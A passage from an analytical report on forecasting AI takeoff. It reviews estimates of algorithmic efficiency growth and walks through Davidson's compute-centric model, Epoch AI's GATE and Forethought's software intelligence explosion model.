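The estimate that software efficiency triples each year helped bring Cotra's median forward to 2030, but estimates of this rate vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold a year, and some other estimates are below threefold.

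### Holding performance fixed

Researchers measure software efficiency by choosing a level of performance and tracking how much computing it takes to reach that level as methods improve. If reaching a certain test score took 10²⁴ FLOP of training in 2023 and 10²³ FLOP in 2025, software became ten times as efficient in two years, or about 3.2 times each year.

Estimates of software progress depend on the performance level researchers choose as the target. The study behind Cotra's rate found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that an easier target would have made software look less important, because older programs could have reached it with somewhat more computing. With a much harder target, older programs might have needed an almost unlimited amount, and nearly all the progress would seem to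 come from better software.

### The pretraining estimate

The usual source for the figure of three times a year is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They studied pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They collected results for more than 400 models and had enough information to use 231 of them, covering 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by how well each model predicted the next word in three standard collections of text.

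They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size and to the amount of text it learned from:

error = a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. To add software progress, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow by a fixed percentage each year even if the real model and dataset stay the same size. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the sum of the two growth rates is the rate at which software increases effective compute.

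*Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore rose about 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The same approach earlier gave a halving time of nine months for image classifiers. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year after updating the data.

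Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Ho and colleagues warn against relying on that figure because no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. They also attribute 60–95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets rather than better algorithms.

### Where the gains came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind the reported 22,000-fold gain in software efficiency. They retrained small language models with individual improvements removed and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the changes they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Adding published estimates for improvements they could not test still left the total below 100-fold.

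They then examined whether the gains grow with scale. Most language models now use the transformer, a network design introduced in 2017. Before that, a common design was the LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to a large 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gives a 352-fold saving from the switch. Giving models more training text relative to their size saves another factor of 3.7 at that scale, and all other changes together save only a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these savings reduce the compute needed about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year.

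This explains most of the gain that Ho and colleagues inferred, but a developer who never trained a large model would have seen little of it. The yearly rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that use a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each word. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers.

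The extrapolation is the weak part of the study. The largest models had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the results are extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Few researchers have worked out how best to train large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The experiments also did not test improvements in training data.

### Estimates from recent models

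The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and scores them on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score, it tracks the smallest training run that had reached that score so far. The median rate across scores is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives about 57-fold. The author's overall forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

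Some of the individual trend lines are based on two or three models, and their slopes range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. A critic commenting on the full version of the post called this spread a sign that the method was unreliable. The critic also noted that developers may tune later models to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, shift some of the computation from training to use.

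Even a perfect measurement of this kind would be a poor guide to a takeoff, because it tracks how quickly cheaper models catch up with a level that someone has already reached. A follower can train a small model on the output of a larger one (distillation). The leading developer has no better model to copy, so its progress may be much slower.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a measure closer to practical work. An AI's time horizon, a measure developed by the evaluation nonprofit METR, is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI completes with a stated probability, here 50%. Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months, but training compute was growing too. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, they compared models within two families, Llama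 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same methods but different amounts of compute. In these families, ten times the compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

Compute grew too slowly to explain the whole trend at that rate. Whitfill and colleagues attribute the rest to software, which would have to become about 3.5 times as efficient each year (95% interval roughly 1.9 to 37). Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines this with 4.5-fold yearly growth in training compute and calculates that software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons (range 31% to 71%). The split is based on only two model families, which may not represent leading companies' models.

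### The cost of running a model

Running a finished model is called inference, and its efficiency can change at a different rate from training efficiency. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. They multiplied the amount of text each model processed by the lowest price any provider charged, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025.

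Among the models that offered the best value at the time, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year. Some of this fall came from cheaper chips and stronger competition. Restricting the analysis to open-weight models reduces the effect of competition, because anyone can download and run these models, which leaves providers little room to charge a large markup. With the fall in hardware prices also removed, the estimated gain from software was 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

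This figure describes the best available deals. When *The Price of Progress* includes every open-weight model, the adjusted figure is 0.85, which would mean that inference became slightly less efficient. The paper attributes this to many developers pursuing other goals, such as speed. Before adjustment for hardware, the price of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because newer models are larger and do more computing for each question.

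| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Period | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Error in predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, training experiments | Error in predicting text, relative to an LSTM | 2012–2023 | 2.1× | None given |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 2019–2025 | 3.5× | 1.9–37× (95%) |
| MIRI | Score on a benchmark index | 2023–2025 | 16–57× | 2–200× (80%, overall forecast) |
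| Gundlach and colleagues, inference prices | GPQA Diamond score, after removing hardware gains | 2024–2025 | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× (90%) |

### Why the estimates differ

Several of the estimates are close to three. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about four in 2025. The estimates measure different things over different periods, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

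Estimates differ partly in how much of the training process they count. Ho and colleagues covered only pretraining, leaving out later stages such as the training that produces reasoning models. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from ten times the training compute. Allowing for such gains, its best guess is that the efficiency of all training combined improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. This guess is a judgement based on the literature, not a new measurement.

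Most studies count better training data as better software, and Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for most of the gain in efficiency. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's outputs, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Studies usually count only the small model's training compute, even though training it required the large one. Distillation can therefore produce a huge measured gain that would not help anyone train a model beyond the existing frontier.

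Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, so the statistical studies must also make strong assumptions. Ho and colleagues in effect assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. According to Epoch AI, Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. For instance, if developers with larger budgets also have better methods, a statistical model may not separate the effect of those methods from the effect of scale.

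*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that improvements shared across the industry raised compute efficiency only 7.5-fold over the period it studies, while the compute behind frontier models grew nearly 5,000-fold. But developers also had their own techniques, which made the compute they needed to reach a given capability differ by up to 61-fold. The 7.5-fold figure therefore excludes much of what a leading company could gain from private research.

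There is better evidence that AI software becomes several times more efficient each year than there is for any exact rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year. Three is a reasonable working figure for pretraining, although it may be too low for training as a whole. A forecast should still hold if the figure it uses is off by a factor of two or three in either direction.

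### Which kind of progress a takeoff model needs

Better training efficiency lets a company reach a given level of ability with a smaller training run. Better inference efficiency lets it run more copies of the finished model on the same chips. Neither necessarily lets AI do new kinds of work, so Tadepalli counts new capabilities separately. For example, if no model can choose a promising research direction, running a million copies will not provide that ability.

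A model like Cotra's, which predicts when a training run will pass a threshold, needs an estimate of the leading developers' training efficiency. A model of what happens after that depends on how many AI systems are doing research, so it has to account for inference efficiency. It must also include how quickly AI takes over the tasks people still do, since those tasks could hold back the rest of the work.

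Developers can trade training efficiency against inference efficiency. By one estimate that Tadepalli cites, they can cut the compute needed for inference about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much for training. Training and inference efficiency can still improve at different rates, and modellers often use the training rate because it has better data. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the inference-price estimate and divides the rest equally among three training estimates. One of these includes only the part of Gundlach and colleagues' gains that does not depend on scale. The combined estimate is that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. This rate contributes more to the uncertainty in Tadepalli's results than all the other inputs together.

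### How the rate moves the date

Suppose that the threshold for human-level AI is six orders of magnitude of effective compute away. If physical compute grows by a factor of c each year and software efficiency by a factor of s, then effective compute grows by c × s, and the wait is

years = 6 ÷ (log₁₀ c + log₁₀ s)

The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). If that growth continues and software efficiency doubles every two and a half years, roughly what Cotra assumed in 2020, the threshold would arrive 8.3 years after the end of 2026, in 2035. If software efficiency instead triples every year, the wait would be 5.6 years, which moves the date to 2032.

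Compute can keep growing fourfold a year only if companies keep sharply increasing their spending. If spending levelled off, compute would grow roughly 1.5-fold a year, the rate at which the computing that a dollar buys has grown. The threshold would then be 20.2 years away with slow software progress (2047) and 9.2 years away with fast progress (2036). Faster software progress brings the date forward by eleven years in this case, compared with less than three when compute grows fourfold a year, because software supplies most of the growth once hardware growth slows.

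Software progress may also speed up, for example if AI systems do more of the research. As an illustration, suppose that efficiency triples in the first year and that its growth rate, measured in orders of magnitude per year, doubles every two years. After two years, efficiency would be growing ninefold per year, and after four years, 81-fold per year.

| Software efficiency | Compute grows 4× a year | Compute grows 1.5× a year | Compute does not grow |
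|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 2.5 years | 8.3 years | 20.2 years | 49.8 years |
| Triples every year | 5.6 years | 9.2 years | 12.6 years |
| Grows tenfold every year | 3.7 years | 5.1 years | 6.0 years |
| Triples at first, then accelerates | 3.8 years | 4.5 years | 4.8 years |

A complete halt in compute growth delays the threshold by seven years if software efficiency triples at a steady rate, but by only one year if software progress accelerates. Forecasters who expect strong acceleration therefore have little reason to worry about a chip shortage, provided software can keep accelerating without more chips. That depends largely on the returns to research effort, r, which the later models estimate.

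### Whether software can improve without more compute

In the table, software and hardware progress are independent, so software efficiency keeps tripling even if companies stop buying chips. The comparison of LSTMs and transformers is evidence against this. If most of the measured gain came from a few inventions that work better at larger scale, then some of the apparent software progress comes from using more compute.

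*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example of how compute can limit the gains from better algorithms. Let T be training compute and A the quality of the algorithms. In the usual formula, capability equals A × T, so better algorithms always help. In the extreme case, they help only while A is below T, and capability can never exceed T². If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Then raising A to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer also has more compute.

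Research also uses compute, because developers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A company with a fixed stock of chips might have many more ideas than it could test.

Whitfill and colleagues built a model in which software progress depends only on the compute available for experiments. If compute growth halves, growth in time horizons also halves. When the model also includes human researchers, the growth rate still falls by about 45%. They applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In that scenario, AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.

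The same assumption has a large effect on the stylised example. When compute growth falls from 4-fold to 1.5-fold a year, software improvement also slows, from 3-fold to about 1.4-fold a year, so it no longer makes up for the slower hardware growth. The wait becomes 19 years instead of 9.2.

This model assumes the dependence on compute without demonstrating it. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out research labour as a constraint rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. The assumption is hard to test against historical data because compute, research staff and software efficiency all grew at the same time.

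In reply to the evidence from past inventions, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have produced methods that need large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If chips became scarce, developers would have a reason to look for methods that work at smaller scale. Epoch AI adds that better data may depend less on scale than new network designs do, and that AI capabilities had recently improved a good deal without much growth in training compute. A very large number of AIs doing research might also find improvements that people have missed, though Epoch AI suspects that these are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already.

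The dispute matters far more for a software intelligence explosion, where the stock of chips is fixed, than for a forecast in which compute keeps growing at its historical rate, because the measured software gains already include any benefit from larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that gains independent of scale amount to only about 9% a year, and at that pace six orders of magnitude would take roughly 160 years. That is too pessimistic as a forecast, because it leaves out most improvements in data and later training and reflects only the work of human researchers. But it does mean that forecasters cannot assume the historical rate of tripling would continue on fixed hardware. The Epoch AI article concludes that compute bottlenecks are probably strong, though it gives about a 15% chance that automated research would produce five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

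## Davidson's model of the passage from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

Tom Davidson, then a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, extended her model to include AI's help with research before it reaches human level. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) measures takeoff from when AI could do a fifth of people's mental work to when it could do all of it, so his takeoff ends at about human level, where Bostrom's begins.

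### The meaning of "readily"

The upper threshold is AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can readily perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or does with the brain, so even a plumber's job includes some. The model weights each task by its economic value in 2020, and the AI can be one system or many specialised ones.

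AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from the engineering and reorganisation needed for AI to take it over, and could finish both within a year if they made it a priority. A system that needs five years of custom engineering before it can process insurance claims does not meet this definition, and neither does one that costs more than the staff it would replace. A task counts towards the percentage even if no organisation has adopted AI for it.

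Davidson also distinguishes performing a task from automating it. AI can perform a task once a single copy can do it, but automating the task requires enough chips to replace everyone who does it now. He measures takeoff from 20% to 100% of tasks automated. He chose 20% as the starting point because AI might reach 5% through one success, such as self-driving cars, and might already have transformed the economy by 50%. World output was about $100 trillion a year and half of it paid for labour, so automating 20% of the work would be worth about $10 trillion a year. In 2023, he estimated that less than 1% had been automated.

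### The training requirement and the effective FLOP gap

The first of the model's two main parameters is the compute needed to train AGI. Davidson's median estimate is 10³⁶ FLOP using 2020 algorithms (the online version of the model uses 2022 as its baseline). He took the distribution from Cotra's anchors and raised it tenfold, because doing all cognitive work is a higher bar than transforming the economy.

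The second number, the effective FLOP gap, is the effective compute needed to train AGI divided by the amount needed to train an AI that can readily do 20% of the tasks. Davidson's best guess is 10,000, which puts the 20% threshold at 10³² FLOP. He considers values as low as 10 and as high as 100 million plausible.

The evidence for the size of the gap is weak and conflicting. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as training GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, which implies a 90,000-fold increase, or almost five orders of magnitude. A comparison with human brains gives a smaller estimate. A brain that is 10% larger is associated with about five more IQ points, so a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points if this pattern held far beyond the human range, which seems enough to cross the gap. An AI model ten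 times as large might need 100 times the training compute, or two orders of magnitude more. But this estimate puts intelligence on a single scale, whereas AI can be far ahead of people at some tasks and far behind at others, which would let it automate the first 20% early.

The gap could also be narrower if fitting AI into part of a job is nearly as much trouble as handing over the whole job, because an AI that can readily do 20% of tasks must then already be close to one that can do everything. But if training with quick feedback is enough for the first 20% of tasks and the rest need feedback over months, the gap exceeds five orders of magnitude.

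The model also needs a threshold for every percentage in between. Its code sets a few points and joins them with straight lines on a logarithmic scale of compute. If R is the requirement for AGI and G is the gap, each point is

compute needed = R ÷ G^(k/7)

where k is a fixed number for each share of tasks. The table gives the results for Davidson's best guesses and for a harder case, in which AGI takes a thousand times as much computing but the 20% threshold is unchanged.

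| Share of tasks | k | Best guess: R = 10³⁶, G = 10⁴ | Harder AGI: R = 10³⁹, G = 10⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10³⁶ FLOP | 10³⁹ FLOP |
| 50% | 4 | 5 × 10³³ | 10³⁵ |
| 20% | 7 | 10³² | 10³² |
| 10% | 8.5 | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| 5% | 9.5 | 4 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Start of automation | 10.5 | 10³⁰ | 3 × 10²⁸ |

### How partial automation speeds up progress

The speed of takeoff depends on how quickly developers cross the gap. At each step the model calculates

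effective compute of the largest training run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

People's own efforts raise all three. Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest run then triples each year until it reaches a ceiling, and world spending on chips doubles about every three years. Research budgets also grow faster. Each doubling of cumulative research spending yields roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar but only 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, so r, the returns to software research, is 1.25. In a simplified version without help from AI, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years.

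AI then takes over part of the research. Suppose it automates half of the tasks. People can move to the other half, which doubles the labour on each remaining task. If AI keeps pace on its own tasks, total output doubles. AI can also do far more than keep pace, but the extra work is worth less and less because the tasks left to people hold everything up. Economists describe this with a "constant elasticity of substitution" function:

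Y = [x·a^ρ + (1 − x)·h^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, x is the share of tasks AI has automated, a is the AI labour on each automated task, and h is the human labour on each remaining task. The parameter ρ measures how well more work on one task makes up for less work on another. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which means that more work on one task makes up rather poorly for less work on another.

If each task started with one unit of labour, h rises to 1/(1 − x). When AI labour per task only matches h, output also rises to 1/(1 − x). When AI labour is unlimited, the first term vanishes, because a large number raised to a negative power is close to zero, and output approaches 1/(1 − x)³. Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2, automating 50% by between 2 and 8, and automating 75% by between 4 and 64. Automating the last tasks raises output the most, because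 each task AI takes over removes part of what was holding back the rest.

The model applies this to research and to the whole economy. More research output improves software and chips, while a larger economy can fund larger training runs. Both increase effective compute, so the next AI can automate more tasks, and the calculation repeats. Davidson assumes that research is somewhat easier to automate than other work, so by the time AI can automate 20% of tasks in the economy, it may be able to automate 40% of tasks in AI research.

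Some inputs stay scarce however much AI labour there is. Hardware research needs equipment, and software research needs chips for experiments. The model represents both as tasks that neither people nor AI can do. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI without any new equipment would raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. Whether software can improve without more compute is disputed. Davidson's model treats this as a parameter, and he had little evidence for setting it.

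### A takeoff of about three years

With the best-guess settings, crossing the gap in the full model takes about 12 years if AI does none of the work, because the model includes delays that the simplified version omits. With AI's help, it takes about five years. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges he considered plausible, and the median takeoff was about three years. This median is shorter than the best-guess result partly because he excluded combinations implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research and development, which ruled out many wide gaps. In some simulations, research was also much easier to automate than other work.

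| Years from 20% to 100% automation | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, simulations | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| AI software and hardware research, simulations | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Whole economy, Davidson's own view | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
| AI software and hardware research, Davidson's own view | 1 | 5 | 25 |

Davidson's own estimates span a wider range than the simulation results because he allowed for factors the model omits. A sudden jump in capabilities could cross the gap at once, and he gave about a 6% chance to a substantial jump near the human range. He also considered a slow takeoff more likely because collecting data, deploying new systems and reassigning staff would all take time.

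The simulations give a median date of 2043 for full automation, with a 10% chance of it happening before 2030 and a 20% chance of it happening after 2070. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement to about 10³¹ FLOP, the median date moved to 2033 and the median takeoff shrank to 1.7 years. Takeoff is faster when AGI is easier to train, because the gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them cannot be larger than the gap between today's AI and full automation. Developers can also cross a small gap quickly by using more of the world's existing chips for a single training run.

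Progress in the simulations looks fairly ordinary until late. Five years before full automation, the median doubling time is 2.4 years for software efficiency and 8.4 years for the world economy. One year before, software efficiency doubles in about ten weeks and the economy in about eight months, although the economic figure is too fast because the model leaves out adoption delays.

Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after AGI. Chips that can perform 10³⁶ FLOP in a training run of about four months can then run some ten trillion copies of an AGI that needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Having so much compute to run models also makes the training threshold less firm. Developers could automate everything before anyone carries out the full training run, by letting a weaker model think for longer or combining the work of many copies. Davidson thought this could reduce the required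 run by one to three orders of magnitude and bring his best-guess date forward by about five years.

### The 2025 re-run

An early 2025 re-run of the model changed two inputs and moved full automation from about 2040, the date under the online model's best-guess settings, to around 2030. The first input was the growth of effective compute, which the original settings initially put at about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, which together imply about 12-fold growth. This change alone moved the date to 2034.

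The second change lowered the training requirement for automating all tasks from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP. The re-run estimated that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could readily automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and were trained with roughly 10²⁷ effective FLOP. In the model, automating all tasks takes about six orders of magnitude more training FLOP than automating the first 1%, and the new requirement applies that gap to the 2024 systems.

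Together the changes gave a date of late 2028. In the central scenario, AI can automate at least 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and all of them in 2028. Full automation comes in 2026 in an aggressive scenario and in about 2035 in a conservative one. The author's average is 2030.

The change to the growth rate is well supported, since most measurements show software improving much faster than Davidson assumed. Inferring the requirement from observed automation is less sound, because one observation cannot determine both the requirement and the gap. In Davidson's interpolation, 2.5% of tasks corresponds to k = 10. If a system trained with 10²⁷ FLOP can do 2.5% of tasks and the gap is 10⁴, AGI requires about 5 × 10³² FLOP, close to the re-run's figure. If the gap is instead about 2 × 10⁶, AGI requires 10³⁶ FLOP, which was Davidson's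 original requirement. Both gaps are within the range he considered plausible.

The observation does show that something in the original settings was wrong, because under them AI automates almost nothing below 10³⁰ FLOP. Either AGI is easier to train than Davidson thought or the gap is wider. The two explanations give similar forecasts for early milestones, since their 20% thresholds differ by a factor of ten, or about a year of growth at 12-fold a year. Their requirements for full automation differ by a factor of 2,000. At the same growth rate, and without help from AI, the lower requirement would be 5.3 years beyond the 2024 systems and the higher one 8.3 years beyond them.

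The 2.5% is also a judgement. The re-run cites tests in which AI matched what human researchers achieved in about four hours on self-contained research problems. These tests do not measure the share of a research budget that AI could save, which the definition requires. Changing the value to anywhere from 1% to 10% moved the date only moderately, but all of these values use research tasks to set a threshold for the whole economy. If research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy, as the model assumes, the requirement is too low. The training figures for o1 and Claude are also rough, because they rely partly on the companies' prices for using the models.

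### When harder AGI brings early automation forward

A critic who examined the code found that the model can give strange results when a forecaster raises the compute requirement for the hardest tasks. Suppose the forecaster decides that AGI needs 10³⁹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶ but has no reason to change the 20% threshold. The gap must then widen from 10⁴ to 10⁷, as in the harder case in the table. This moves investor wake-up, at 6% of tasks, about two and a half years earlier.

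This result comes from the part of the interpolation below 20%, because the formula in effect stretches the whole curve around the 20% point. The compute needed for 5% of tasks is the 20% threshold divided by G^(2.5/7), so widening the gap lowers the compute needed for 5%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about easy tasks. In the harder case, the compute needed for 6% falls about tenfold, from 5 × 10³⁰ to 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

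The critic proposed setting the lower thresholds at fixed fractions of the 20% threshold. Making AGI harder to reach then does not change the wake-up date, and takeoff lasts 11 years instead of 8.6. In Davidson's defence, tasks that are spread widely above 20% may well be spread widely below it too, so a wider gap could be a reason to expect earlier automation of easy tasks. That inference is reasonable if the forecaster has learned that tasks vary more in difficulty than expected, but not if they have learned something only about the hardest tasks, for example that those tasks need months of feedback in training.

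The same critic disputed one of Davidson's main conclusions, that for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives sooner. Davidson reasons that a wider gap lowers the 20% threshold, so AI starts to help with research earlier. This argument does not depend on the odd behaviour below 20%, but it assumes that the gap widens while everything else stays the same. In practice, the causes may be connected. If companies struggle to fit AI into their work, takeoff is slow, but AI also contributes less to research. When the critic widened the gap to 10⁷, lowered ρ in research to −1.25 and removed the option of using longer thinking in place of training, takeoff was slower and AGI came later, with the training requirement unchanged.

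The list of tasks is also fixed as of 2020. If automation creates new work that AI cannot do, AI could perform every task on the list without replacing every worker. Davidson suggested including the new tasks in the training requirement. But to set that requirement, the forecaster would have to know before running the model how many new tasks would appear by the time AGI arrived.

### GATE

In 2025 Epoch AI, which programmed Davidson's model, released a successor called GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), which covers all labour, including physical work. The paper describing it, *GATE* (2025), sets the threshold for full automation at 10^36.5 effective FLOP, with a range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. The figure comes from Cotra's report, but GATE measures software efficiency relative to 2025, while Cotra used 2020. If efficiency tripled each year in between, GATE's threshold is over 200 times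 as high as Cotra's when both are measured in the same units.

GATE replaces Davidson's series of points with a single straight line on a logarithmic scale:

share automated = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log S) ÷ (log T − log S)

C is the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted for extra compute used to run the model. T is the threshold for full automation, and S is where AI begins to automate more than the initial 10% of tasks. With the default settings, S is about six orders of magnitude below T, so each tenfold increase in C beyond S automates another 15% of tasks. If a user raises T without changing S, no task becomes easier to automate. The initial 10% is an estimate of what computers had already automated, based partly on world spending on chips, so it is not comparable with Davidson's percentages.

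Automating a task also requires enough computing power to run the AI. *GATE* assumes that replacing a worker takes at least 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest tasks and 10²⁴ for the hardest, a figure based on Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. The computing power available for running AI at the start of 2025, about 10²⁸ FLOP a year, could therefore have supplied ten trillion digital workers for the easiest tasks but only 10,000 for the hardest, even if AI had been able to do them.

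Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) has no wake-up point, because an imaginary planner who foresees the benefits of automation chooses how much the world invests. Spending therefore rises long before AI produces much. In the results announced with the model, investment in computing can exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. Even with conservative settings, the world accumulates enough effective compute within two decades to automate most tasks. The economy grows at 2 to 20 times its usual 3% a year while automation is under way.

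These results follow largely from the assumptions that every task becomes automatable with enough compute and that software can replace people even in physical work, without robots. With the default settings, the planner immediately devotes 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. The model has more than forty parameters, and some surprising outputs may be errors produced by the program that solves it. Epoch AI therefore does not treat the results as its own forecasts and considers the general patterns more reliable than the numbers. The prediction that investment should surge ahead of revenue is useful as a general pattern, but the two-decade figure is weak evidence about when AI will reach human level, because it depends on a threshold taken from the biological anchors.

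## Forethought's model of AI that can do all AI research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, sets its threshold at AI that can do all of AI research and development. Eth and Davidson chose this threshold because the feedback loop requires only AI research. It is narrower than the threshold in Davidson's takeoff model and GATE, which both run until AI can do all the work they include, most of it unrelated to improving AI.

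### ASARA

Forethought calls AI that can do all AI research ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". ASARA can substitute for any remote research worker at the companies that advance the state of the art. It can choose research questions, design and run experiments, and build the next system.

Eth and Davidson also hold the stock of chips fixed from the moment ASARA arrives. They don't expect this to happen, but assume it to isolate the effect of software. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion often point out that better chips take years to design and manufacture, but this matters much less if better software on existing chips is enough to cause one. A software intelligence explosion would also undermine regulations that rely on tracking chips or the size of training runs, because AI could become far more capable without much change in either.

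The definition covers what the AI can do, but not how many copies a company can run. The first ASARA might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. Chan and colleagues estimate millions of AI researchers because they assume ASARA would need much less computation, similar to current systems. OpenAI can generate roughly 10¹³ tokens (pieces of words) a day, and a model produces about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher one working day. Dividing the two gives 20 million researchers, and the estimate allows for a tenfold error in either direction.

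In a follow-up, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden stipulate that ASARA replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, so research labour grows 900-fold. This threshold is much higher than automation alone, since a company could in principle automate its research by replacing each person with one slightly better AI system.

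### From research effort to r

Even after full automation, progress speeds up only if improvements do not become hard to find too quickly. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. In their example, two papers double software efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers.

If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second doubling needs six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the third needs 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. The workforce keeps growing, but progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and the workforce would become infinite after eight months. Progress speeds up whenever each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the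 one before, because the workforce doubles each time.

Economists describe the same contest with an equation from Charles Jones's 1995 work on growth, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply to software:

growth rate of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, L is research labour and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up progress at a given moment, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as software gets better.

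Efficiency grows at a steady rate when the rise in L^λ exactly offsets the fall in A^(−β). This happens when efficiency doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research labour. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to software research.

Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L grows in proportion to A. The equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

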